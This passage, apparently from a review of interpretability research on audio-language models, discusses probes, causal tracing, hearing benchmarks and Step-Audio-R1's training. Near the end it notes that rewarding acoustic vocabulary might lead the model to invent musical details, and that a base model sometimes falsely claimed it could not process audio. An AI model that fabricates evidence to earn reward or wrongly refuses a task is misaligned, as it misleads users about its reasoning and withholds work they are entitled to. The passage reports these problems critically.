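| Emotion | 5 | 28.8 / 33.5 | 30.9 / 43.2 | 29.9 / 64.4 |
| Animal | 9 | 27.5 / 18.7 | 29.0 / 68.2 | 28.2 / 88.8 |

Models tended to be more accurate on properties they resolved in earlier layers. Yang, Ho and colleagues suggest that resolving a property early leaves more layers to refine the answer, but the property being easy could explain both the early resolution and the higher accuracy. For the two Qwen models, the pattern is statistically significant only when gender is excluded, which leaves three properties.

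They also report that when a model answers wrongly, the right label often ranks first in a middle layer and then drops. Part of this pattern follows from how they selected the recordings. They chose ones the final layer got wrong, so its score on them is zero by definition, and any earlier layer that is sometimes right must score higher. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the model identifies the sound and then loses that information.

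They also tested attention, the mechanism by which the vector at one position in the sequence draws on vectors at other positions. When they stopped the last position from drawing on the audio, accuracy usually dropped a lot. The models were therefore still using the audio vectors as they answered, and had not fully summarised the sound in the vectors for the question's words.

#### Laughing and whispering

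*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) traced speaking style through complete models. Four people said the same sentences in seven styles, including laughing and whispering, so the words did not reveal the style. The researchers trained each probe on three speakers and tested it on the fourth. With seven styles, chance accuracy is 14.3 per cent.

| Accuracy (per cent) | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
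|---|---|---|
| Probe on best encoder layer | 82 | 85 |
| Probe on mapped vectors | 79 | 81 |
| Probe on middle of backbone | 79 | 78 |
| Probe on end of backbone | 79 | 74 |
| Written answers | 20 | 54 |

A probe could read style slightly more easily from the end of Qwen2-Audio's backbone than from the end of Qwen2.5-Omni's, yet Qwen2-Audio's answers were far worse. It recognised 1.2 per cent of the whispered clips and 17.4 per cent of the laughing ones, while Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 93.9 and 85.1 per cent. A probe's score is evidently a poor guide to how much of the information a model will use. Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's better answers to its training to produce speech as well as text. That is plausible, but the models also differ in age and training data.

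The gap between the probes' results and the models' answers is somewhat exaggerated. The probes learned the seven styles from labelled examples, whereas the models had to describe the tone in their own words, and a program then searched their replies for keywords. The program took the first match and counted "amused" as happy, so it may have marked a reply like "amused, laughing" wrong.

A third model, Chroma, shows why a falling probe score doesn't prove that information is gone. The probe's accuracy dropped from 85 per cent in the encoder to 57 at the start of the backbone, then rose to 80 twelve layers later. Later layers can't recreate information about a sound once it is lost, so the information must have survived in a form the probe couldn't read, or reached those layers by another route.

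Some properties of speech do seem to become harder to recover in later layers. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) used probes to look for pain in voices reading neutral sentences. The probes did best in the first blocks of the encoder and steadily worse after that. Even loudness and pitch became much harder to recover inside the language model. When speakers stated their pain in words, accuracy rose almost to its maximum within the encoder and stayed there.

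Some designs also make it hard to separate hearing from using what was heard. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) studies a model with no dedicated audio encoder, so the 48 layers of its language model have to do both.

### Does the model use what a probe finds?

The standard objection to probes is that they can find information that the model never uses. A vector with thousands of numbers records many things, and some will correlate with the right label by accident. If laughs in a dataset last longer than sneezes, a probe for laughter may only be measuring clip length.

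Controls can rule out some of these accidents. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) statistically removes the effects of clip length and 18 simple acoustic features before training its probes. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) compared each encoder with an untrained copy with random weights. In three of their four models, probes on the mapped vectors identified a speaker's emotion 28 to 35 points more accurately than probes on the untrained copy. In the fourth, Phi-4-multimodal, the encoder did worse than its untrained copy on one emotion dataset, which is good evidence that this model failed to hear the difference between emotions.

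Even with these controls, a probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the vectors and see whether the answer changes.

One method, causal tracing, compares three runs of a model. Suppose the model gives "cough" a probability of 80 per cent with the recording and 20 per cent with silence. In the third run, the researcher uses silence again but copies in one vector from the run with the recording. If the probability of "cough" rises to 65 per cent, that vector has restored (65 − 20)/(80 − 20), or three quarters, of the recording's effect. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applies this to each layer and position to map where sound influences the answer.

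Peng and Nuchged copied vectors between recordings with the same words but a different tone of voice, and added a vector pointing from one tone towards another. Both changes moved the answers in the expected direction, so what the probes found was connected to the output. But the changes pushed the model towards one answer in general and did not selectively correct its mistakes. A change that makes a model answer "question" more often for both statements and questions shows that the vector can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses it to tell the two apart.

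Gao and colleagues applied the method to conflicts between sound and text, copying vectors from a run with only the sound into a run with misleading text. Copying them at the last position before the answer restored the answer that fitted the sound in 81 per cent of cases on average, while copying them at the audio positions never did. They conclude that the model retains the answer that fits the sound and that the conflict changes only how the model reads it out.

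Both figures need some care. A vector copied just before the answer may contain little except the answer, so copying it would naturally restore that answer. These models process a sequence from left to right, so if the recording came before the text in the prompt, the audio vectors were identical in both runs and copying them could not have had any effect. Still, the result fits Cho and colleagues' finding that feeding vectors from a late layer back into an early one increased models' attention to the audio.

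*From Semantics to Readout* tested grounding by giving a version of Qwen2.5-Omni, trained to give times, pairs of questions about different sounds in the same recording. Copying the vectors for one sound's name into the other question, in the early and middle layers, moved the predicted start time towards that of the first sound. The sound's name therefore influences which time this model gives, whereas the 2021 baseline mostly marked whatever stood out.

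The most direct way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates linear erasers, which delete from a model's vectors whatever a linear probe could use to identify a given property. If erasing the difference between coughs and sneezes doesn't change the model's answers, the model wasn't relying on that difference in the form the probe had found.

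In AudioLens, Yang, Ho and colleagues tried a small repair to DeSTA2. They took its vector from the layer where the right animal most often ranked first and added it to the vector five layers later. Accuracy rose by 16.3 per cent in relative terms, which is about three percentage points if the model started near its average of 18.7 per cent. They also chose the strength of the change by comparing results on the test recordings. The improvement is therefore only weak evidence that DeSTA2 had already recognised the animals.

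### Louder, higher, longer

A model that can't tell which of two sounds is louder probably doesn't fail for lack of world knowledge. *AV-Odyssey Bench* (Gong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeafTest, which has four such tasks with 100 two-option questions each. People can easily hear the differences. The table gives percentage scores for three of the seven models tested.

| Task | Sounds | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
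|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many sounds? | 3 to 8, separated by silence | 81 | 55 | 50 |
| Which is louder? | 30–60 against 70–100 decibels | 60 | 62 | 58 |
| Which is higher? | 100–500 against 1,000–2,000 hertz | 52 | 54 | 58 |
| Which is longer? | 1–3 against 4–6 seconds | 84 | 89 | 57 |

With 100 questions, guessing will usually score between 40 and 60, so the results give little sign that any of these models could compare pitch. The models date from 2024. The comparisons also require slightly more than hearing, because a model has to keep the two clips separate and remember which came first. If a system evens out the volume of each clip before processing, it would also erase the difference in loudness.

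Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *VocalGrad*, avoid both problems by using one clip at a time. They took speech recordings and changed a single property over the course of each one, such as volume, pitch or background noise. The model only has to say whether the property increases or decreases. People were right 94.4 per cent of the time. The best of five models, Kimi-Audio, scored 51.8 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent.

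For most of the models, the answers barely depended on the recordings. Audio Flamingo 3 answered "increase" to 0.7 per cent of the questions and Step-Audio 2 mini to 87.0 per cent, although half of the changes were increases. Rewording the questions changed these biases but hardly improved accuracy. Replacing the speech with plain tones raised accuracy slightly on some properties, but no model exceeded 70 per cent on any of them, so the words in the speech can't be the main problem.

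Probes revealed two kinds of failure. For volume, noise and roughness, a probe on the last layer was almost perfect. For other properties, such as pitch and speaking speed, probes could read the information in early layers but less well towards the output. Ryu and Yanaka then trained Kimi-Audio on 10,800 examples of each change, first adjusting only the output layer and then all of the model's linear layers. These are some of the results, in per cent.

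| Property | People | Before training | Output layer trained | All linear layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100.0 | 56.5 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Volume | 100.0 | 50.5 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Pitch | 84.7 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 98.7 |
| Vibration | 99.3 | 47.6 | 53.3 | 99.2 |

This is some of the best evidence that the same model can fail in different ways. Kimi-Audio's last layer contained the information about noise and volume, but the model didn't output the right word. For pitch and vibration, the earlier layers had to change as well as the output. The training does not show that the original model could already judge pitch, since thousands of examples can teach a new skill. The changes to the audio are also artificial, and Ryu and Yanaka don't claim that the results carry over to natural recordings.

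Ryu and Yanaka's probes only had to detect whether a clip got louder or quieter, by 12 to 36 decibels, while *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* tried to recover the measured loudness of each voice. This difference may explain why Ryu and Yanaka's results seem to conflict with the fading of loudness in the pain study.

### The correlation of 0.945

Gong, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe basic hearing as a bottleneck for reasoning. In *Probing Audio-Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models through the Lens of Audio*, they compared models' scores on the later version of DeafTest with the models' accuracy on 4,555 questions that combine text, pictures and sound. They found a correlation of 0.945, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

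That may be right, but a correlation across models can't establish it. Models with more parameters, better data and more training tend to do better at nearly everything, including following instructions and choosing between lettered options. Let *G* be this general quality, *D* the DeafTest score and *R* the reasoning score. If *D* and *R* are related only through *G*, then

r(D, R) = r(D, G) × r(R, G).

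Two correlations of 0.972 with general quality would produce 0.945, even if hearing had no effect on reasoning at all.

Two closely related models could also produce most of the correlation. In the 2024 scores, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash averaged 69 and 65 per cent over the four tasks, while the other five models averaged between 45 and 56.

A better test would change what one model hears and keep everything else the same. Wei and colleagues' experiment with written descriptions of the sounds came close to this, but it couldn't separate failing to hear from failing to use what was heard. It would also be useful to train a model only to compare loudness and pitch, then check whether it got better at reasoning about other recordings.

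### Reasoning from imagined text

A model can also ignore the sound in its written reasoning. The *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, says that earlier audio-language models often did worse the longer they reasoned. The report attributes this to "textual surrogate reasoning", in which a model reasons as if it had a transcript or caption instead of a recording. Asked why a song is sad, such a model might cite lyrics that mention sadness instead of the minor key and falling melody, as it should. StepFun says this happens because the models learned to reason from examples written by text-only models.

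StepFun applied the remedy in repeated rounds. It chose questions that require attention to acoustic detail and had the model write several chains of reasoning for each. It then trained the model on the chains that mentioned acoustic features, were logically coherent and reached the right answer where one was available. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a correct answer earned 0.8 points and the presence of any reasoning earned another 0.2.

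The resulting model did much better overall than its predecessor, Step-Audio 2, but the gains were uneven. Scores are in per cent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Step-Audio 2 | Step-Audio-R1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | Spoken logic problems | 59.1 | 98.7 | 92.1 |
| Spoken MQA | Spoken mathematics | 88.8 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| MMSU | Understanding speech | 64.3 | 75.9 | 82.9 |
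| Wild Speech | Conversation | 51.1 | 70.6 | 76.4 |
| MMAU | Speech, music and other sounds | 78.0 | 77.7 | 78.9 |

The largest gain was on spoken logic problems, where an accurate transcript should be enough to find the answer. On MMAU, the only one of the five benchmarks that covers music and everyday sounds, the new model did no better than the old one. These results are good evidence that the training improved reasoning about speech, but they don't show that the model now bases its reasoning on the sound.

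StepFun's other main evidence is a comparison of training with and without the 0.2-point reward for reasoning. Without the reward, the reasoning shrank from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500, and accuracy on MMAU was 76.5 per cent instead of 77.7. On the 1,000-question version of MMAU, that would be a difference of 12 questions, which could be due to chance. The model also received the reward for any reasoning, whether or not it concerned the sound.

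The filter checked only that the text mentioned acoustic features. In one of StepFun's examples, the model describes a 28-second song as being in C sharp minor at around 72 beats per minute, with a note held for 3.2 seconds. StepFun doesn't report whether these details are correct. A model trained on many music reviews could invent them, and a filter that rewards acoustic vocabulary might encourage it to. On TAG-Bench, where invented times lower the score, Step-Audio-R1 had an mIoU of only 11.0, and thinking variants in general had mixed results.

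Researchers could test the reasoning by changing the recording. Raising the song by two semitones should change the stated key to D sharp minor, and slowing it by a tenth should lower the stated tempo to about 65. They could also replace the song with silence, as Chen and colleagues did with other reasoning models. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) notes that another project, Omni-R1, had already questioned how much the audio contributes in such tasks.

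StepFun also found errors that a benchmark would count as failures to hear, though they had nothing to do with the sound itself. Its base model was given 5,000 questions about recordings, and 6.76 per cent of its replies wrongly stated that it couldn't process audio. Filtering out such replies during training, and then training on 8,000 pairs of good and bad replies, reduced this to 0.02 per cent.
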